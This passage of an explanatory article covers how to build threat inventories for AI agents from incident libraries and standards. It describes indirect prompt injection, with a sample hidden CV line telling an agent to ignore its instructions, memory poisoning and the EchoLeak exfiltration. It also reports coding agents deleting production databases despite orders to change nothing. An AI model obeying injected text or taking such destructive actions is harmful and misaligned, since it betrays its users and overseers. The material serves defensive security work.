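# Threat actors, attack techniques and vulnerabilities of AI agent systems: building an inventory from real incidents

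## What a threat inventory for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Agents run shell commands, change cloud servers and send payments for their users, so an error or an attack can now delete a database rather than just produce bad text. A threat inventory records what the people responsible for one such system have considered, linking who or what could set off harm to the technique, the vulnerability and the consequence. Security teams kept similar inventories for ordinary software before agents existed. Most of their vocabulary carries over, but some of it needs adjusting because a language model handles instructions differently from a database or a web server.

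### The parts of an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for comments from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to tools. An example makes the parts easier to see. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses a system that scores CVs for recruiters. Suppose that system can also act, by updating the applicant database and sending email. It is then an agent, and it has these parts:

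- The model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text.
- Instructions: the developer's standing description of the job, and the recruiter's request of the moment.
- Tools, which are functions that the scaffolding runs when the model asks for them, such as opening a file or sending a message.
- Credentials, the passwords and access tokens with which those tools log in.
- Memory, meaning notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next.
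- Outside content: CVs, web pages, incoming mail.
- Sometimes other agents, for instance one that books the interviews.

A session runs as a loop. The scaffolding assembles the instructions, the request and any relevant memory into one text and passes it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool with the stored credentials, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, until the job is finished.

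Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides the same parts slightly differently, into six components, with a separate one for planning but not for credentials. An inventory should probably list credentials separately, since they determine the most damage an agent can do. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM agents security duality* that tools turn a small deviation in the model's text into data access, code execution or a transaction, and that the danger grows when an agent holds broad or long-lived permissions its task does not need. Memory adds another risk, because an agent can retrieve a corrupted note weeks later and treat it as trusted context.

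### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose an applicant adds a line of hidden text to a CV, telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that uses text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. This injection is indirect because the text was in content the agent read, and the applicant had no access to the agent itself.

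This tends to remind programmers of SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web page, the website pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs the result. Parameterised queries fix this flaw by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes the developer's rules, the recruiter's request and the stranger's CV. Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the scaffolding merges sources of very different standing into one context and the model cannot reliably tell which passage came from whom. Chu describes the same fault as an inverted ranking. The developer's word should count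 most, followed by that of the operator who deploys the agent, then the user's, and finally content from the environment. Yet most implementations feed tool outputs back to the model without marking how far to trust them.

David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection in the way they can fix SQL injection. This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. Developers can make a successful injection less likely by training models to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, marking the data as data, or trying to detect attacks. Filters for known phrases are less effective because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

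David C's alternative is to treat the model as a "confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone with less authority persuades to use its authority on their behalf. On this view, the impact of an injection is the worst the attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. For planning purposes, anyone who can send the recruiter a CV should therefore count as having access to the applicant database and the outgoing mail. David C also gives a different remedy, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own.

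A useful entry on prompt injection names the tool, permission or missing check that would let an injection do damage in the particular system. "The model is open to prompt injection" is true of practically every agent, so a defender can't use it to decide what to fix.

### How one entry links cause to harm

An inventory entry has seven fields: actor or trigger, entry point, technique, vulnerability, asset, consequence and evidence. Several of these terms have competing definitions, so we should choose one for each before going further.

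A threat actor is a person, group or organisation that intends to cause harm or to gain something without authorisation. NIST's online glossary includes a broader definition of *threat actor*, which covers any source of risk that can lead to a harmful impact. The narrow sense is more useful here, because the broad one would count a careless test script as a threat actor. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* uses "threat source" for the wider idea, which includes hostile attacks, human error, failures of equipment or software, and disasters. The guide gives the example of a server that goes offline. A denial-of-service attack could have caused this, or a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Because the same outcome can have any of these causes, the inventory field is called "actor or trigger".

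Tactics and techniques describe what an attacker does. The terms come from ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the "why" of a step and a technique is the "how". For an intruder who wants passwords, the tactic is credential access, and one technique is copying stored credentials out of a computer's memory. For the recruiter's agent, indirect prompt injection is a technique that could serve several tactics, such as getting a first foothold or taking data out.

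A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products, while a vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that someone can exploit, or that an ordinary event can trigger, to cause harm. MITRE's *About CWE* describes the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of weaknesses. SQL injection is on that list, but a publicly known SQL injection flaw in a particular product gets a CVE identifier, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. NIST's guide also includes vulnerabilities outside code, in poorly defined processes, in governance and in dependence on suppliers.

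"Hazard" is the most confusing term. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the part of an agent's environment identified in an incident report as the cause of the harm, such as a test suite connected to a live database. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that has not yet led to an incident but plausibly could. We use the first sense from here on. The same live database can be both a hazard, when an investigator traces damage back to it, and a vulnerability, when a defender finds it beforehand.

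Wang and colleagues define an incident as an event in which something an agent did with one of its tools either led to harm or gave an attacker what they wanted at a victim's expense. They include demonstrations on shipped products. That is defensible, but the inventory's evidence field then has to record whether an entry is a realized harm, which a real party suffered, or a demonstrated attack, which researchers showed to work without any real victim.

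The table shows two entries for the imaginary recruiting agent, one with an attacker and one without.

| Field | Applicant manipulates the agent | Routine work goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actor or trigger | An applicant who wants an interview | The recruiter's request to test a change to the database |
| Entry point | Hidden text in a CV | The request itself |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection | None |
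| Vulnerability | The agent can approve candidates without a human check while it reads strangers' files | Tests run on the live database, with credentials that permit deletion |
| Asset | The shortlist | The applicant records |
| Consequence | An unsuitable candidate advances | The company loses the records |
| Evidence | An illustration by David C, with no incident attached yet | A real incident with a similar hazard in Wang and colleagues' collection |

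Entries often depend on one another. NIST's guide recommends analysing vulnerabilities in sequence, as a scenario, rather than scoring each in isolation, because an attacker may be able to reach some only after exploiting others. If the agent writes notes on each CV to its memory, the injected line could still be there in next month's recruitment round. The entry for the CV should then link to an entry for the memory.

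An entry in a threat inventory describes a way harm could happen, but it does not yet amount to a risk. NIST's glossary has more than twenty definitions of *risk*, and the dominant one makes it a function of how bad the consequence would be and how likely it is. Estimating that likelihood takes separate work.

### Target, tool or source of harm

An agent can be the target of an attack. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies the case as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm to a customer.

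An agent can also be an attacker's tool. Chu cites Anthropic's disclosure of the first espionage campaign that an AI orchestrated, GTG-1002.

Some incidents have no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

A workable way to tell whether an agent is a tool or a target is to ask who gave it the job. If the attacker did, the agent is a tool, and the victims are usually elsewhere. If the attacker has to turn the agent against the people it serves, for example with a malicious email, the agent is a target, even though it also ends up doing the attacker's work. Many security documents leave out agents used as tools. NIST's request for information excludes the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, and Chu's survey excludes human misuse such as automated phishing.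 This exclusion may be reasonable for a company that only uses an agent internally, but it is hard to justify for one that rents agents out to strangers.

NIST's request for information also has a category for harm without an attacker, separate from adversarial attacks and deliberately backdoored models. It covers the risk that an uncompromised model does damage, for example by gaming its specification or pursuing misaligned objectives. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. An inventory that limits this category to misaligned models would leave out most of the incidents people have reported.

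### Reasoning from the design and learning from events

One way to fill an inventory is to start from a diagram of the system and ask of each part who can write to it, what it can reach and what would happen if its contents were hostile. NIST's guide allows the analysis to start from threats, assets or vulnerabilities. Chu's survey is a detailed example of working through a system's parts. It pairs each of seven layers of an agent system with each of four classes of delay between planting an attack and its effect, which gives 28 combinations to check. It also lists six classes of actor whose honesty a designer might wrongly assume: developers, operators, users, peer agents, suppliers and whoever controls content in the environment.

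The great advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on past incidents. For example, an attacker can plant a false note in an agent's memory in one session that takes effect in another. Chu observes that the planting looks like a normal write and the effect like a normal read, and that neither session contains evidence of both. The agent's owner may never learn that there was anything to report, so a list of past incidents would probably miss the attack, while a designer who asks who can write to memory would identify it.

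Design-based threat lists tend to omit failures that no adversary triggers, because security analysts imagine adversaries and design tests around them. Kumar and colleagues compared their library of 487 public records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case contains an attacker's instruction, whereas the library includes 92 failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of them with realized harm. Leaving these out is reasonable for InjecAgent, which was designed to test indirect prompt injection, but a team that took its inventory from such a test suite would have no entry for any of the 92. Design-based lists can include such failures. NIST's guide listed human error and equipment failure as threat sources in 2012, well before language-model agents, but people seem to forget them when the subject is attacks.

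Learning from incidents corrects that habit but introduces another, because an incident library contains only what somebody noticed, chose to publish and described well enough to code. For 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent took the action, the first source is the same independent research site. Successful controls are seldom reported, and a feature released last week has no incident history. A threat's absence from the library is therefore weak evidence that the inventory can omit it. It is sensible to use both methods and note in the evidence field whether each entry rests on a real loss, a demonstration or only an argument from the design.

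Public catalogues save some of the work, but they list different things. ATT&CK and its counterpart for AI systems, ATLAS, list techniques. CWE lists types of weakness, and CVE lists vulnerabilities in named products. The AI Incident Database and Kumar and colleagues' registry list events. MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public incident reports and threat intelligence, so it misses some techniques that victims and researchers have not disclosed. Kumar and colleagues link their records to ATLAS and CVE entries where they can, but they do not treat a missing link as a sign that no known technique or vulnerability was involved.

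## How an incident becomes a usable record

A news story about an agent that wiped a database is hard to compare with other incidents until someone decides whether it belongs in a collection, whether the collection already has it, and how to label it. The Agent Incident Registry is a good example of these decisions because Kumar and colleagues designed its fields for agents rather than for AI in general, and published their rules with a version of the registry frozen on 5 September 2026.

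### From a lead to a numbered record

The registry covers generative systems and physical autonomous ones, such as self-driving cars. An event qualifies if the system acted, was the target of an AI-specific attack, produced output that a person then acted on, or went through a defined security test. The event must also involve a characteristic of agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. These criteria exclude deepfakes, audits of biased output and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text.

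The team searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find candidates that described the same event, the team looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

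Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animal twice. Kumar and colleagues rule out using duplicate reports in the same way to estimate how many incidents the search missed, because their channels overlap and nobody sampled them at random. An event that reaches one channel is more likely to reach the next.

To enter the registry, a candidate needs at least one supporting page that the team has fetched and a verbatim quotation from that page that establishes the event or vulnerability. Fifty-two leads failed this test and remain in quarantine, excluded from all the statistics. The curators preferred first-hand sources, such as a vendor, a court or the researcher who found the flaw. They rated 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. The admission rule keeps out stories recalled without a source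 and lets a reader check a record in a minute or two. It doesn't establish that the quoted claim is true, so a vendor's mistaken account of its own outage would pass.

Each record gets a permanent identifier. The deletion of a production database on Replit, for example, is AIR-2025-0061. The registry never reuses a number, and if the curators merge two records, they keep one number and make the other an alias for it. A security team can therefore put the identifier in the evidence field of its inventory and expect it to lead to the same event later, provided the registry stays online.

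The inventory counts records, each of which may represent a single event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A malware campaign with hundreds of infected packages counts once, and so does one company's lost database, so a percentage of records is not a percentage of victims. If attackers later exploit a vulnerability that already has a record, their campaign gets a second record only if it has its own source and raises a separate question about harm.

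### What the curators code

The table lists six of the main fields. Its last column applies the codebook to the Replit deletion.

| Field | Possible values | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent; a person acting on AI output; neither, because the AI was the target; neither, because someone only elicited a response | The agent |
| Disclosure class | In the wild; safety failure; responsible disclosure; research demonstration | Safety failure |
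| Realized harm | True or false | True |
| Autonomy level | Assistant; approval-gated copilot; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack surface | Enterprise assistant; coding agent; browser agent; computer-use agent; consumer chatbot; autonomous operations; agent framework; MCP server; skill or plugin; multi-agent system; memory store; other | Coding agent |
| Trigger family | Indirect prompt injection; direct prompt injection; malicious component; conventional vulnerability; misuse; physical environment; autonomous action with no adversary; other | Autonomous action with no adversary |

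An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The twelve surfaces include both whole products, such as a browser agent, and components, such as a memory store, so a record can have more than one surface.

"Who acted" matters for choosing a defence. If a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, the lawyer took the harmful step, and restricting the chatbot's tools would not have prevented it. The curators flag 113 records in which it is debatable who acted.

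An incident's autonomy level depends on what happened in the event, regardless of how the vendor advertises the product. Replit's agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task a user had given it, so it counts as semi-autonomous. EchoLeak, the demonstrated email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, gets the lowest level, "assistant", because Copilot retrieved the malicious email during a conversation the user had started, even though the user never had to click on it.

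A record should have separate fields for disclosure class and realized harm. Attacks in the wild usually hurt someone and research demonstrations usually don't, but there are exceptions. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. In another, researchers found 11,908 credentials that still worked, and the affected vendors had to revoke or replace keys. An attack in the wild can also fail, and a failure without an attacker can be a near miss. With a single field, a curator would have to misstate either how such an event came to light or what it did. The share of records with realized harm also depends largely on the mix of disclosure classes, so anyone using that share needs to see the two separately.

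### Why "unknown" must differ from "none"

A guardrail is a control that should stop or limit an agent's action, such as a prompt for human approval. The registry lists eleven kinds of guardrail, plus "none" and "unknown". Curators enter "unknown" when the source doesn't mention a guardrail, because the company may have had one that the journalist didn't report.

For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not reveal how any control performed, so the curators marked the outcome "unknown". If they had written "none", those agents would appear unprotected, and a reader might conclude, without evidence, that almost any guardrail would have prevented most incidents. Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their quantitative analysis. The Agent Incident Registry's website describes guardrail presence and outcome as coded on every record, which is accurate only if "unknown" entries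 are included.

The field for tool access is even less useful. It is "unknown" in all 487 records, so it can't help fill an inventory's vulnerability field from the registry.

The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI, has a different policy. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to avoid routine "Unknown" tags in the fields for developers, deployers and harmed parties, and to enter a supported role such as "scammers" or leave the name out. This is sensible for names, because an "Unknown Actor" tag would look like a single organisation involved in hundreds of incidents. But an empty field does not show whether an editor looked and found nothing, so the same rule would be bad for recording guardrails.

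### Who checked the labels

One curator assigned or settled the registry's initial labels. A second person then reviewed all 487 records with those labels visible. Such a review catches omissions and careless errors, but a reviewer who already sees the label "semi-autonomous" may simply accept it.

Inter-rater agreement measures how often people who code the same material separately choose the same label. The registry has no such figure because nobody recoded it without seeing the first answers. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes a stricter procedure for an optional set of harm labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Two annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. This takes much more labour, which may be one reason relatively few incidents have these labels.

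It is also unclear whether a person or a set of rules first coded the records. The Agent Incident Registry's website describes a rule engine that classifies records and a curator who reviews them, but according to the paper, the curator assigned the initial labels. The two accounts may be compatible, since the paper also describes using rules to group the triggers into families and to map records to a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP. For 175 records, that mapping was done by rules alone.

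The authors' employer sells agent-security products, and they declare this as a conflict of interest relevant to both collection and coding. The company benefits if agent incidents look numerous and existing libraries look inadequate. Independent recoding is therefore more valuable, though the conflict doesn't show that any label is wrong. In September 2026, a correction process independent of the company and an open licence for the data were both still only planned, and the website asked people to contact the company before reusing the data.

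### How the other libraries differ

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, and an incident is the editors' short account of one event. The editors may attach many reports to one incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

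Its editors also separate incidents from "issues", which are risks of harm without a harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this split, modeled on aviation and computer security databases, after a backlog formed of submissions that didn't meet the criteria for incidents but seemed worth keeping. Under the current guide, a proof of concept with no victim is normally an issue, so a search of only the database's incidents will miss many of the demonstrated attacks that the Agent Incident Registry includes.

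Under the guide's rules, a near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event qualifies, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually doesn't. This keeps many trivial events out of the database, but it also excludes most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, even when someone reports them.

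Deciding what counts as one event is difficult for any incident library. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and editors could justify either one record for the whole scandal or one for each family. Widely used products raise a similar problem, because the same failure can recur for thousands of users. The database calls a repeat a "variant" if the system, causes and harms are all similar to those of a known incident.

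The database's information on causes is incomplete. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, it had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET's harm labels and 188 had labels from Goals, Methods, and Failures, a scheme for classifying technical causes. That scheme lets annotators mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only source is a newspaper article. Krawczyk and colleagues found that core fields, such as title, date and deployer, were still filled in much more reliably than optional ones.

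The OECD's monitor uses language models for most of this editing. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model uses three of the articles to write the summary and assign the harm labels. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims.

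This is fast but poorly suited to technical investigations. The monitor writes its summary when it adds an event, and it collects further articles for only four days. A company's post-mortem often takes longer than that, so it may be recorded as a separate event. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* shows what such a record leaves out. It names the model, the coding tool and the company, labels the harm as economic and reputational, and attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. Defenders would also want to know which credential allowed the agent to delete the backups and which controls should have stopped it, but the record has no field for either.

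AIAAIC, a manually curated repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, covers a wider range of events. Its definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), includes public events that only potentially cause harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a tracker that relabels incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, risk domain and severity across ten kinds of harm, and gives a confidence level for each classification. Relabelling makes the incidents easier to compare, but it can't recover facts missing from the original reports.

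*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, a community of trusted contributors who exchange protected, anonymised data about incidents in working systems. The submission format is based on STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging threat information between security tools. Contributors might share details that they would not give a newspaper, but outsiders cannot check those details.

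| Library | One entry | Source | Main gap for an agent inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Public disclosures from 17 channels | Tool access always unknown, control outcomes mostly unknown |
| AI Incident Database | An event with harm or near harm | Public reports | No core fields for permissions or guardrails; causes optional |
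| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard | Clustered news | No explicit fields for trigger, permissions or guardrails |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Public sources | No explicit fields for how an agent failed |
| MIT tracker | A relabelled incident | AI Incident Database | No explicit fields for how an agent failed |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | A contributed incident | Trusted organisations | Closed to outsiders |

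### What aviation and breach reporting taught

NASA's long-established Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. People are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA because it doesn't regulate them and removes identifying details before releasing a report. Several people may report the same event, so ASRS combines their reports into one incident, much as the Agent Incident Registry merges its candidates. ASRS warns users that its reports cannot show how often something happens or establish a stable trend. Collecting more reports doesn't solve this, because people still choose what to report.

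VERIS, a scheme for coding data breaches and other security incidents, describes each incident by four elements: the actor who caused it, the action they took, the asset affected, and the attribute of the asset that was compromised, such as confidentiality or availability. The action categories include error as well as hacking and malware, so coders can record accidents as well as attacks. The VERIS Community Database applies the scheme to publicly disclosed breaches. The database carries a warning that disclosure laws skew its contents, because organisations that must report breaches appear more often than those that don't have to.

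The four VERIS elements fit the Replit deletion quite well, except for the actor. The action was an error, the asset was a database, and the attribute was availability. But VERIS normally divides actors into external, internal and partner, which are categories of people and organisations, so someone coding the incident would have to blame the user, the platform or nobody in particular. Recording who acted in a separate field avoids this problem.

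Fixed categories also protect privacy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends them over free text for standardised reports on compromised agents and cites VERIS as an example. Each category needs to be broad enough to contain several reports, because a rare combination of industry, product and date can identify a company. But if nobody keeps the original text, later coders cannot split a category that turns out to be too broad. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based scheme that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A reasonable compromise is to publish the categories and keep the text under restricted access.

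### What a public report leaves out

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors include training, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, interpreted, decided or acted, though the paper's use of the term does not imply a human-like mind.

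EchoLeak illustrates the limits of public evidence. From the published advisories, an investigator can infer that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter the malicious email or to block the outgoing data. The advisories do not reveal whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it produces before acting. These traces are useful but imperfect evidence, since they don't always match the process that produced the action. Investigators would also need a history of changes to Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

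Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers should keep for investigators. A report should give the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, and the name, version and powers of each tool, along with redacted log extracts. Developers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, each tool call and its result, details of how the agent got access to the tool, and the tool's state before and after the call. With these, an investigator could answer the questions about permissions that remain unanswered in every record in the Agent Incident Registry.

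Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, extend the list for cases in which an attacker compromised the agent:

- everything the agent read from and wrote to memory, to reveal tampering;
- the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, and the identity under which the agent made each tool call;
- the tools and autonomy the design allowed, and those the agent actually used;
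- messages between agents, and the trust boundaries that were supposed to separate them.

An inventory is more useful if it separates what an agent was allowed to do from what it actually did, because a permission that went unused in one incident, such as permission to delete records, could cause a later one.

Their list also includes the authentication tokens that the agent used. Recording an identifier for each token would be safer than recording the token itself, because the incident file would otherwise contain working credentials. Pustozerova and colleagues worry more generally that an attacker who knows the reporting format might design an attack that the report would not capture, or might attack a company specifically to force confidential details into a report.

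Logs can also be deleted before anyone knows they matter. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for longer when its usage policies were violated, and that some business customers could arrange for no storage at all. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory and it takes effect eight months later, the company could have met the six-month minimum and still have no record of who planted it.

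### Confidential and mandatory schemes

MITRE's exchange is voluntary and confidential. Mandatory schemes now exist too, but they cover few kinds of incident. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise.

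The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the scheme may not produce much data for a while because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead, including those on systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk also report to the AI Office. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the most detailed EU guidance on incident reporting, is written for these providers.

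California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The definition covers catastrophic harm, theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers one kind of event that has not yet harmed anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

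Most of the agent incidents described so far would probably fall outside these laws. Pustozerova and colleagues note that compromise alone does not trigger Article 73, so a vulnerability like EchoLeak is reportable only if it leads to a listed kind of harm. They suggest EU aviation law as a model because it combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed and protects reporters from punishment. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

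The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the provider of the recruiter's agent would have to report serious incidents. If the agent deleted the applicant database and the company restored it from a backup the same afternoon, the event would probably not count as serious, and newspapers would be unlikely to report it. The only usable record would then come from whatever the company had decided in advance to keep.

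## Deciding which threat actors are in scope

Analysts describe threat actors by their attributes because no inventory can name everyone who might attack a system. Most attackers stay anonymous, groups split up or rename themselves, and two security companies may use different names for the same group. The attributes are intent, capability, resources, access, and tolerance of exposure, meaning how little the actor minds being detected. For the recruiter's agent, "an outsider with little skill who wants an interview and hopes nobody notices" is a usable description, even though it could fit thousands of people.

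### Describing an actor without a name

Four published schemes cover these attributes, though none was designed for AI agents.

| Attribute | NIST's guide | STIX 2.1 | Intel's library | RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Five-level scale | List of motivations | Hostile or not, plus an objective | Fixed: theft of an AI model's weights |
| Capability | Five-level scale | Seven levels of sophistication | Four levels of skill | Number and experience of the people |
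| Resources | Part of the capability scale | Six levels, from individual to government | The same six levels | Budget and time |
| Access | Insider or outsider | "Insider" types only | Internal or external | What the attackers have before they start |
| Tolerance of exposure | Part of the intent scale | No field | Visibility | No separate measure |

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* also rates how narrowly an adversary targets one organisation. Its scales combine traits that are better rated separately, such as determination and the desire to stay hidden. An extortionist and a spy may be equally determined, but the extortionist has to reveal the attack to get paid. The spy wants to stay hidden for years, so logging and alerts matter more against the spy.

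The guide lists three kinds of threat source that involve no adversary. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work, such as an administrator who gives the agent the wrong password. Structural sources are failures of equipment or software under conditions outside the expected range. Environmental sources include floods and power cuts. None of these involves intent, so the guide rates them only by how far their effects could spread.

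STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, lists twelve types of threat actor, including activist, competitor, criminal, nation-state and "unknown". Its vocabulary of roles includes "agent", which means someone who carries out an attack, not an AI agent. STIX is inconsistent about accidents, because it defines threat actors as having malicious intent but includes the accidental insider as one of the twelve types.

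Intel's Threat Agent Library, which Timothy Casey described in 2007, defines about twenty types of threat actor, such as the disgruntled employee, the government spy and the untrained employee. Each type has fixed values for attributes such as how far the actor will break the law. The library gives people in planning meetings a common list to choose from, so they spend less time arguing about the different actors each of them has in mind.

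RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) grades operations rather than actors, which is sensible because a state can also run a cheap, careless attack. The lowest of its five operational capacity levels covers operations by roughly one person working for several days with up to $1,000. The middle level covers about ten experienced professionals for months with up to $1 million, and the highest covers about a thousand people for years with up to $1 billion. But someone who can run hundreds of AI agents may need far fewer people, so an inventory should probably count agents and computing power among an actor's resources.

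### A rule for who is in scope

An actor is in scope if it can reach an entry point and would gain from an asset. Reach can be indirect, as when a job applicant reaches a recruiter's agent through a CV without logging in to anything. Gain includes revenge and amusement as well as money. The asset may be the agent itself, which an attacker could use against other people.

Both conditions depend on the system, so whether an actor is in scope can change even if the actor doesn't. If the recruiter's agent never opens web pages, the people who write them are out of scope, but they come into scope once someone gives the agent a browser.

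The table applies the rule to the recruiter's agent.

| Actor | How it reaches the agent | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside authors of content the agent reads | CVs and incoming mail | An interview, or other applicants' data |
| Malicious users | The chat window | Records they may not open themselves |
| Insiders | Rights over the agent's instructions, credentials and logs | Revenge, a bribe or a job for a friend |
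| Suppliers of tools and packages | Code or instructions that the agent loads | Credentials from many customers at once |
| Criminal groups | Any of these routes, or an unpatched server | A ransom, or identities to sell |
| States | Any of these routes | Details of people applying for sensitive jobs |
| Other agents | Messages, for example from an agent that books interviews | Usually whatever the person behind them wants |

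Outside authors are the easiest group to overlook because they may never touch the company's computers. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warns of indirect prompt injection through web pages and community messages. The warning also covers suppliers, because the "skill packages" that users download to extend an agent may contain malicious instructions or links to malware. If someone else corrupted a supplier's package, that person is the threat actor, the package is the entry point, and the supplier is also a victim.

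Malicious users are a minor concern if three trusted recruiters use the agent, but a major one if the company rents it out to anyone who pays. States may be out of scope for a bakery hiring counter staff, but not for a defence contractor.

Criminals can attack a company's agent systems without getting hired there. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a security vendor's analysis of seven incidents, describes an actor called JADEPUFFER that used an AI agent to break in through a known flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI workflows. The actor then extorted money over databases. When one step failed, the attacking agent diagnosed the problem and issued a correction within 31 seconds. A company that builds its own agent on such a platform and leaves the server open to the internet gives criminals an entry point that doesn't involve prompt injection.

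The rule deliberately leaves out capability, so it doesn't exclude actors for seeming too unskilled to succeed. Skill is difficult to judge from outside, and attackers can now get some of it from a model.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal about skill

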